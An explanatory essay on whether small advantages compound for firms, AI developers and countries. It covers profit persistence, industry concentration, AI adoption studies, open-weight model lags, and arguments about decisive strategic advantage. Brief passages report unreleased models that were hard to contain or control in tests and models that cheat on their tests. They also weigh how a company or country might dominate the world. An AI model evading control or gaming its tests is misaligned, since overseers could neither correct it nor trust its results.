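If λ is 0.5 and a is 0, a firm that starts 10 points above average falls to 5, then 2.5, and eventually toward zero. If a is 1, it falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and levels off at 2, because the long-run level is a/(1 − λ). Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* (1986) followed almost 600 large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. Their profits moved toward the average, but the firms that started out most profitable still had above-average profits in his long-run projections. The results cover only firms that survived, not those that failed or were bought.

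Even if the firm reinvested all of this extra profit at the same return, it would grow only 2 percentage points a year faster than its competitors. At that pace, it would need more than two centuries to go from 1 percent of its market to half. Most firms couldn't sustain even that, because a new factory or shop tends to earn less than the best existing one.

### Why rivals don't copy good management

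Good management could be this kind of lasting advantage. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) had interviewers question managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They scored each firm on 18 practices, such as whether it tracked problems on the production line and promoted people for good work. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son.

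A survey can't rule out that firms succeed first and then pay for better management, but an experiment in India comes much closer to doing so. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and four colleagues gave randomly chosen textile plants several months of free consulting on basic methods, such as recording defects and keeping the yarn store in order. Productivity at these plants rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with plants that got only a brief diagnosis. Within three years, the firms that had received help also opened more plants.

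Most of these methods had been standard elsewhere for decades, but many owners hadn't heard of them or didn't believe they would be profitable. Others already thought their factories were well run. Badly run firms survived partly because tariffs kept out foreign cloth. Well-run firms grew slowly because owners hesitated to trust anyone outside the family to run a plant, so a firm's size depended heavily on how many male relatives the owner had.

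*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that about nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices, often after a manager left. They were still better run than the comparison plants. The methods had spread to other plants in the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms. This is good evidence that firms can fail to copy a valuable and completely public method for years. But the plants' advantage also shrank because they dropped practices themselves, which would happen even if no rival learned anything.

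### A century of growing concentration

The evidence so far suggests that few firms stay far ahead for long. But large firms as a group account for much more of the economy than they did a century ago. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) used old tax statistics to measure the share of corporate assets held by the largest 1 percent of American corporations.

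| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Manufacturing changed most before the 1970s, and shops and services afterwards. Most discussion starts with data from the 1980s, so people tend to look for recent causes and miss the earlier rise.

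The figures for sales are lower. The top 1 percent of corporations increased their share from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018, which means the group's sales grew about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than those of all other corporations. A gap this small would be hard to notice in any one year.

The top 1 percent is also a very large group, with some 58,000 of the roughly 5.8 million corporations in the United States in 2010. Concentration in a group that large is very different from the outcome in models where one party ends up with everything. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the 20 or so biggest companies tend to find weaker trends. In manufacturing, though, the 100 largest firms' share of assets rose from about 20 percent in 1909 to over 50 percent in the 1970s.

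Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026), in *Business Concentration around the World*, found that sales and income became more concentrated in ten other market economies, much as they did in the United States. NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* summarizes the result as a rise in the sales share of the top 1 percent of businesses from around 50 to around 80 percent in many countries. Employment mostly did not become more concentrated.

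### Efficient firms or protected ones

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) attributes the increase since the 1980s to the success of the most productive companies, which it calls superstar firms. As customers found it easier to compare prices and quality, more of them moved to the sellers offering the best value. In the average American retail industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 15 percent in 1982 to about 30 percent in 2012. Workers' share of income fell most in the industries that became most concentrated. It fell mainly because business moved to firms that already spent less of their revenue on pay.

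In this account, a small edge can make a firm much larger without compounding. Suppose one firm charges 5 percent less than its rival. If customers are so inattentive that a 1 percent lower price raises sales by only about 5 percent, the cheaper firm sells 29 percent more than its rival. If comparison websites raise that response to 20 percent, it sells 2.8 times as much. The firm's share rises once and then stays the same, unless its edge grows or customers become even more attentive to price.

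Other economists see growing market power. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average American markup, the percentage by which a price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Oxford Analytica's *More concentration, less dynamism may dampen US growth* describes work by New York University economists who blame high entry costs, weaker competition policy and business lobbying. It argues that technology can't be the cause, because Europe had the same technology without the same rise in concentration.

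In the longer records, Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann find rising concentration in Europe too, which weakens that last argument. But those records don't settle what happened after 2000, when American and European competition policy differed most.

Profits are another reason to doubt that market power explains the whole century's rise in concentration. If large firms had grown mainly by overcharging, profits should have risen as a share of sales. In Kwon and colleagues' data, that share had no long-run trend. It fell slowly from the 1940s to the 1980s and rose slightly afterwards. Rising concentration also accompanied faster growth in output, which is hard to reconcile with monopolists restricting supply. The small increase in profits since the 1980s is still compatible with some extra market power in recent decades. A firm with high markups may also report ordinary profits if it spends the difference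 on software, research or advertising.

National figures can also mislead about the choices a customer has. Suppose ten towns have one hardware store each, and a chain opens a second store in every town and takes half the business. The largest firm's share rises from 10 to 50 percent nationally. Within each town, the largest firm's share falls from 100 to 50 percent, and customers can choose between two stores for the first time.

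Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, found this pattern in much of the American economy after 1990. But Smith and Ocampo (2025), in *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration*, used census records of what each store sold and found that local retail concentration had risen almost in parallel with national concentration. Smith and Ocampo have better sales data, so the hardware example probably fits the early years of a chain's expansion more closely than the later ones, when the old store has closed.

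### A stable group with changing members

The largest firms' combined share of sales can grow even as the firms in that group change. If the ten largest companies go from 40 to 60 percent of sales and seven of them are new, sales have become more concentrated, but most of the original leaders have lost their place. Only a firm that stays at the top can build power that nobody can remove.

| Largest firms at the start | Years | Still among the largest |
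|---|---|---|
| 20 largest in each of 60 countries | About 1910 to 2018 | 13.6% |
| Fortune's 500 largest American industrial companies | 1955 to 2018 | 21% |
| Fortune's 100 largest American companies | 1955 to 2020 | 17% |
| 20 largest in each country | 2000 to 2018 | 43.8% |

The international figures come from Faccio and McConnell's *Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?* (2025). Ma, Pugsley and colleagues traced the 500 industrial companies in *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (2025). Another 21 percent of those companies survived only as part of a company that had bought them, sometimes after they got into trouble. The 100 companies come from Mind Matters (2021).

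Most of the newcomers were older firms. Mind Matters reports that the average age of the top 100 rose from 63 to 100 years. Ma and colleagues found that the leading American manufacturers of 1917, 1955 and 2018 all came largely from one generation, founded between about 1880 and 1920. Different firms from that generation led at different times. Of the 388 industrial companies on Fortune's 2018 list, 137 belonged to it, but only 50 of those had been among the top 388 in 1955. The other 87 had spent decades as smaller firms.

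Ma and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which mass production suddenly became cheap to adopt around 1900. Firms founded then could build themselves around it more easily than older firms could. They also got slightly better with practice every year, so later entrants were always a little behind. Random variation determined which firms from that generation were at the top at any time. This is the best historical case for a small advantage that lasts a century, but a whole generation of firms shared the advantage, and no single firm could rely on keeping it.

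Retail had no such generation. The largest retailers and wholesalers were on average 60 to 70 years old whenever the researchers looked, because newer companies kept replacing them. In the model, retailers don't seem to improve with practice. Ma and colleagues suggest that improvements may be hard to spread across hundreds of stores, or that rivals can copy them too easily. Unlike a chemical plant, a supermarket is open to any competitor who wants to look around.

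Some firms stay at the top for reasons unrelated to how well they make decisions. Faccio and McConnell counted a firm as politically connected if one of its top managers, directors or large shareholders was a member of parliament or a minister. Between 2000 and 2018, connected firms were more than twice as likely as others to remain among their country's largest, although they were no more profitable or productive. Innovation also helped firms stay among the largest, but less than political connections did.

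Evidence from Italy suggests that political connections help firms keep their position, rather than politics just attracting firms that would have lasted anyway. Laws passed there in 1943 and 1944 cut large firms' ties to the fascist regime, and the firms that lost their connections became much more likely to lose their position. Across countries, connections protected firms mainly where both foreign trade and foreign investment were restricted. Where either was open, foreign competitors could still displace the old leaders.

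### Do firms that invest in AI grow faster?

*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each listed American company invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 by searching hundreds of millions of résumés and job advertisements for AI skills. Companies that invested one standard deviation more than others ended the period with about 20 percent higher sales and 18 percent more employees. Most of the growth seems to have come from new products, and the study found no clear gain in productivity.

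Twenty percent over eight years is a growth-rate gap of about 2.2 percentage points a year. The benefits increased with a firm's initial size, from weak or absent in the smallest third of companies to strongest in the largest. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. A data advantage could explain this, since large firms have more records to train models on, but they also have more money and more products to improve.

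Firms that were about to grow anyway may have hired more AI specialists. To account for this, the researchers compared companies that recruited from universities with strong AI research with those that recruited elsewhere, and got similar results. But specialists who built prediction models were scarce in 2015, and a small firm can now rent a capable language model for a few dollars, so large firms may no longer have the same advantage.

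More recent evidence is less uniform. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that using AI in American factories lowered productivity and profits at first, particularly in older businesses, which had to change established ways of working. The early adopters that survived went on to grow faster, but counting only survivors probably makes AI look better than it was.

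*AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 12,000 firms in Europe and estimates that AI raised output per worker by about 4 percent without reducing employment. Medium-sized and large firms gained most, as did firms that also paid for training and software. This is a change in the level of productivity, so it permanently raises a firm's growth rate only if it recurs or funds the next improvement.

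Many managers had noticed no effect from AI by the end of 2025. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported that it had not changed their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Younger and more productive firms were the most likely to use AI, so the gains may go first to firms that were already more productive than their rivals, though not always larger.

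## Does AI weaken the forces that pull leaders back?

Most firms that pull ahead eventually slow down. A large company is hard to manage, good methods spread slowly inside it, the best opportunities run out, and rivals learn. AI could make a large company much easier to run and help it spread good methods to every branch. But AI also helps rivals catch up, unless the leader has a model that nobody else can use.

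### Running a company from headquarters

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot have much of the necessary knowledge. Firms have the same problem on a smaller scale. The manager of a chain café knows that the office across the street empties early on Fridays, but nobody at headquarters does.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI removes much of this limit. It turns local knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy, such as sales records that reveal the quiet Fridays. It also lets headquarters process far more data than human managers could.

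Their model asks whether the manager or the chain should own a café. A manager who owns her café has more reason to improve it, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she breaks with the chain. A chain that owns all its cafés can coordinate them better. If there are many cafés, central ownership is sure to be more efficient when

K × λ > N × (1 + α)

N is the number of cafés and K is the number that headquarters can keep track of. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her café with the others. α is the fraction of her effort's value that she could still get if she ran the café without the chain.

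Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 50, coordination must make the managers' effort more than 2.4 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the threshold drops to 1.2. The condition assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, central ownership brings no gain from coordination, and the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek would have expected.

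Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to direct when each store mixed dough, what it baked and when it handed out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017.

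These examples make the argument plausible, but both systems are much older than today's AI, and large chains had other advantages, such as cheaper supplies. Any large chain can also adopt central control, so two chains that do may both outgrow corner shops without either gaining an advantage over the other.

The economist Avi Goldfarb replied to the chapter in a companion piece, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He points out that headquarters also has hard-to-copy knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while local staff often just follow a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the sales forecasts and stock planning that only a chain could once afford, so she might leave the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He also says that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why powerful AI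 would spread less widely than personal computers or the internet did.

Which effect is stronger probably varies by industry, depending on whose knowledge is scarcer. Both can occur together, as they do on online platforms, one of Goldfarb's examples. Millions of small sellers on Amazon and Shopify choose their own products and prices, but they depend on the platform for payments or delivery, and the platform can raise its fees.

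### Copying the best manager

Some of the Indian textile plants that received free consulting dropped good methods after a manager left. An AI manager would not leave, and the owner could run a copy of it in every plant.

Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes an essay in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument about fully automated companies. Patel thinks people focus too much on how clever each AI will be. He expects the larger advantage to come from AIs being digital, which means they can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved" very quickly.

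Suppose a company has ten equal plants, and its best manager gets 17 percent more out of a plant than the others, the same gain that consulting brought to plants in India. If she can run only one plant, she raises the company's total output by 1.7 percent. Ten copies of an equally good AI manager would raise it by 17 percent. That gain comes only once, but the company could then try a slightly different version of the manager in each plant and copy whichever did best. Repeating this might raise its growth rate as well as its output. But copies share their mistakes, so all ten may order too much cotton in the same year.

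The AI manager must also be good enough to be worth copying. Epoch AI's publication list, *Our latest work*, includes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Research differs from running a textile plant, but the result suggests that a company relying on public models for its decisions would often be copying a mediocre employee. Computing power is less of an obstacle. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future if they run on cheap models.

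### Opportunities still run out

A company with a thousand excellent AI buyers can handle more purchases, but the supply of cheap steel stays the same. A lamp dealer with a better agent still runs out of lamps, and a trading fund still pushes up the price when it buys.

AI can extend a company's advantage to decisions its staff had no time to make, as Walmart's negotiation chatbot did. Each of these decisions is usually worth little, or the company would have paid someone to make it. The total gain can still be large for a company with 100,000 suppliers, but it stops growing once the software covers all of them.

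AI could also help a leader tell skill from luck sooner, because software can complete enough independent contracts to test an edge much faster than a human buyer can. The leader can then drop a method that was only lucky before risking much on it, and rivals can do the same with their own methods.

### Rivals can buy the same model

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of AI ability fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

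The price falls fastest just after a score is first reached, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down.

Suppose a builder pays $1 million a year to run an AI purchasing system that gives it a 1 percent edge. If prices fall at the average rate, a rival who waits one year pays about $77,000 for the same performance, and one who waits two years pays about $6,000. If every builder then buys the system, the edge disappears. Benchmark scores measure useful work imperfectly, so the price of useful work may fall more slowly, but even if it fell half as fast, small rivals could catch up within a few years.

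But always having the best model is expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the newest models rises 3- to 18-fold. A large firm could therefore stay ahead by always buying the latest model, even though each model gives it an edge for only a few months. The fastest trading firms also keep their lead by replacing their equipment before rivals catch up. Buying the latest model works only if it makes noticeably better decisions than last year's, and a model that is twice as good at mathematics may not save a firm any more money when it buys cement.

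Rivals can also use open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The original developer can't withdraw the model or raise its price. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each model's weights became public with the release date of the first public proprietary model that had at least the same score on one index.

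| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These lags show no clear trend over more than two years. If the leading developers' advantage had been compounding, the open-weight models should have fallen further behind.

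The lag depends on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a longer lag for hacking and computer security. The lag may also have been longer in practice than the scores suggest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the best open models of mid-2026 could do many of the same programming tasks as the leading proprietary ones.

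The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. The best score on Epoch AI's index of general ability has been rising by 14 points a year, so a model three months behind is 3.5 points behind. If progress became twice as fast, a model three months behind would be 7 points behind.

Firms that prefer proprietary models can choose among several good ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model ranked first and OpenAI's ranked fourth, 22 points behind. A gap of that size means people would prefer Anthropic's answer over OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time. That is a real advantage, but a company that wants it can rent the leading model.

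### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting shows how quickly AI can make a rare skill common. A few professional forecasters used to be much better than software at estimating the probability of events such as elections and wars. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, but it had been 20 points a year earlier.

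In 2025, an organization that employed such professionals had an advantage over one that relied on bots. By 2026, it had lost most or all of that advantage on this kind of question. That didn't necessarily mean every organization could now forecast as well, since these were the best bots and their builders may have put a lot of work into them. A good bot can also answer thousands of questions in the time a professional takes to answer one, so the next advantage in forecasting may come from asking more questions, or from private information that the bot can use.

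### Models that developers keep for themselves

Nobody can rent a model that its developer refuses to sell. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years.

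Some employees want to keep future models internal, while others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Mills's sources are anonymous and don't quantify the gap, but there are many of them, and the proof is public evidence of what an unreleased model can do.

A developer can use such a model for AI research to build its next model sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* examined how well OpenAI's agents handle different kinds of work.

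According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between March and October coding agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

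Even if agents succeed often, the tasks left to people limit how much a project speeds up. Suppose a project consists of many two-to-four-hour tasks done one after another. If agents did 46 percent of them instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish 1.85 times as fast. At March's rate of 23 percent, it would finish 1.3 times as fast. Checking the agents' work would reduce these gains, but agents could also run experiments that people would not have had time for. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many bottlenecks and people still decide what to pursue.

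Rivals have research agents too, so a developer gains an advantage only if its agents are better or it uses them better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly improving at the skills AI research requires. But a rival with an equally good model still has to pay for it and organize the work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some people at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, smaller laboratories would also need good workflows and enough people to supervise the agents.

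Supervision also slows the leaders. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A developer that cared less about safety could skip both, but a model that cheats on its tests may also produce incorrect research.

### When a private lead would compound

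A private lead compounds if it produces more lead than rivals take away. Suppose a developer is six months of ordinary research ahead, and each month of lead makes its research 10 percent faster than its rivals'. It then gains an extra 0.6 months of progress every month. But rivals learn from its publications, its products and the people they hire from it. If this closes 15 percent of the gap each month, they regain 0.9 months. The lead therefore grows each month at the rate

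r − d

Here r, the rate at which a lead produces more lead, is 10 percent a month, and d, the rate at which the edge decays, is 15 percent. The lead shrinks by 5 percent a month and halves in about 14 months, because it needs ten months to produce another lead of the same size but lasts less than seven months on average. If the two rates were swapped, the lead would double in about 14 months.

If instead a larger lead did not speed up research, the payoff would be additive. A developer whose research always ran 20 percent faster than its rivals' would gain 2.4 months on them each year, however far ahead it was, and edge decay would eventually cancel that gain.

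Keeping a model private can increase r, because rivals must do their research with weaker models. It can also reduce d, because rivals can't study the model's answers or train their own models on them. But the developer gives up income from selling access, and it needs a lot of money to train the next model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Mills describes how developers could get around this problem by keeping their best models inside the company and selling products made with them.

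At least two companies have strong private models, so neither can be sure it is ahead. Outsiders can't measure r or d inside these companies. The steady lag of open-weight models suggests that decay has so far kept up with whatever the leaders gained from using their own models. But Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, open-weight models would catch up with the last public ones, and the measured lag would fall to zero even if the real lead was growing.

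## Could a modest lead in AI let one company or country outgrow the rest?

For countries as for companies, a lead in AI compounds only if it adds to itself faster than rivals erode it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly everything. Doing so might give it a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The country would not have to attack anyone or break international norms.

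### Growth that speeds up

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. With no growth-rate gap between them, countries keep their relative sizes.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can automate mental and physical work. Today a country can't quickly turn extra income into extra workers, except through immigration. With AGI, it could spend the income on computers and robots, which would generate more income to spend on more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

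He illustrates this faster-than-exponential growth with an equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is initial output, t is the number of years and k is the strength of the feedback. The economy's growth rate is k times its output, so doubling output also doubles the growth rate. Output becomes infinite when kY₀t reaches 1, and an economy that starts larger reaches this blow-up date sooner.

Suppose two countries that don't trade start with 51 and 49 percent of world output, and the larger one grows at 3 percent a year at first. The larger country's blow-up date, when its output would become infinite, is 33 years and 4 months away.

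| Time | Larger country's output, compared with the start | Its doubling time | Ratio of larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 23 years | 1.04 |
| 30 years (90% of the way) | 10 times | 2.3 years | 1.4 |
| 33 years (99%) | 100 times | 12 weeks | 5 |
| 12 days before the blow-up date (99.9%) | 1,000 times | 8 days | 42 |

For 30 years the smaller country stays fairly close to the larger one. The gap widens almost entirely at the end, when the larger economy grows at speeds no real economy could sustain indefinitely, because mines, power stations and factories take time to build. The smaller country follows the same path 16 months later. If growth stopped speeding up once output doubled every 2.3 years, the larger country's lead would level off at about 1.5 to 1.

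An economy with a larger initial lead can outgrow the rest at a slower growth rate. In Davidson's example, an economy that is 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

*The free world must prevail*, part of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts that growth could reach tens of percent a year and that the leaders' economies would far outstrip the others within a decade. But fast growth, such as the 30 percent a year in the second row of the table, doesn't separate countries unless one of them started well ahead or grows much faster than the rest.

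The two countries in the table make equally good decisions. The larger one grows faster because it is larger, whether its size comes from population, oil or an early start in AI. Better decisions could have almost the same effect. If two countries started equal and better decisions raised one's initial growth rate from 3 to 3.12 percent, the faster-growing country would be about 40 times as large as the other shortly before its blow-up date. More chips or a higher savings rate could do the same, so a country that outgrew the world would not necessarily have made better decisions.

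Growth must also stop eventually. If both countries reach the same technological limits, the smaller one catches up. Davidson suggests a leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that had 90 percent of world output and took 90 percent of the solar system's resources could keep its share even after others matched its technology.

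### Four objections

Davidson first considers trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If other countries traded with each other but not with it, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks AI could let one country outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 73 percent. The comparison is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and a small share is easier to multiply than a large one. An alliance would need less growth than a single country, since by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already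 produce just over half of world output.

The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still produce more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. But a break in trade might not hurt every country equally. A country that lost access to ASML's machines could lose the industry that had put it ahead.

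Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods to others. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar models much easier to build.

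A government that wanted to stop diffusion would have to block sales that benefit its own companies. Suppose an American company could earn $10 billion by having its AI direct workers in German factories that build robots. The company and the factory owners would both gain, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots and engineers could take them apart. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside any one country, so there would be many such deals. Davidson thinks a government might block them if a small group had seized power, or if an alliance of democracies extended today's limits on chip exports to AGI.

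The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled ahead of the rest, and describes a plan to establish American dominance partly through technology exports. Exports bring in money and may make customers dependent, but they also spread technology that a country would need to keep to itself to outgrow the rest of the world.

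Finally, people may refuse to join a group that plans to outgrow the rest, because doing so would set a precedent that could be used against them. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can band together and leave 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter an alliance with a strong common ideology, or a single country whose government can stop regions from breaking away. There is no direct historical test, because nobody has yet outgrown the world in this way.

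### Could a single company do it?

Davidson considers this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labor, adjusted for quality, but few factories.

Davidson values the world's productive buildings and machines at about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of them and had nine months before a rival caught up, its robots and factories would have to double every month to exceed that total, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He estimated that they would double in about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later thought the company more likely to succeed, because its AI might be far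 more advanced when the nine months began.

A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that help rivals copy it. But it would have to keep governments from intervening throughout its growth. It would also need a monopoly, which no company has now, since several developers have models of similar quality.

### How short a lead could be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that an AI project might need a lead of only months or a few years to gain such an advantage. He began with military history, where iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was during the Industrial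 Revolution, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

The leading project could pull ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything that others published and keep its own discoveries secret. Spies might be too slow to help its rivals. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a transition.

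He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas and its nearest rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the project is a year ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas in only five weeks, and the project needs 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

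Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Similarly, the countries with 51 and 49 percent of world output stay 16 months apart. Public discoveries act like a wind that pushes both cars. If they supply 90 percent of the leader's progress, its lead in time shrinks greatly.

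Kokotajlo still thinks a short lead would be enough for a project that managed to keep it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's AI, but not over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind.

### Can copying keep up?

In 2025 Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that leaks and copying would still happen at human speed. If AI makes one country's progress 100 times as fast as normal, and foreign engineers need six months to take apart its newest robot and build their own, the leader will make progress in those six months that would normally take 50 years. He also expected fewer leaks, because the important secrets would be in AI systems rather than in people's heads.

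Davidson answered that the foreign engineers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying a robot at least as much as inventing one. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson accepted that copying could be too slow if the followers' AI were six months behind during very rapid progress. But he expected them to get AI about as good as the leader's once software progress slowed, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come.

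The evidence so far suggests that rivals copy AI advances quickly. Open-weight models have appeared within about six months of public models with similar scores. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI leads erode much faster than talk of an arms race suggests, mainly because computing has become much more efficient. In *As the world debates the risks of AI*, Chan and Castillo (2026) quote a researcher who calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile", even though the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips.

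China's lag in AI may be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. When an economy grows by a few percent a year, nine months of growth makes little difference to its size. If progress were 100 times as fast, nine months would bring as much progress as 75 years at today's pace. We can't tell from today's lags how well followers would copy leaders at that speed, because people still do much of the work for both.

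### Does trade hold a leader back?

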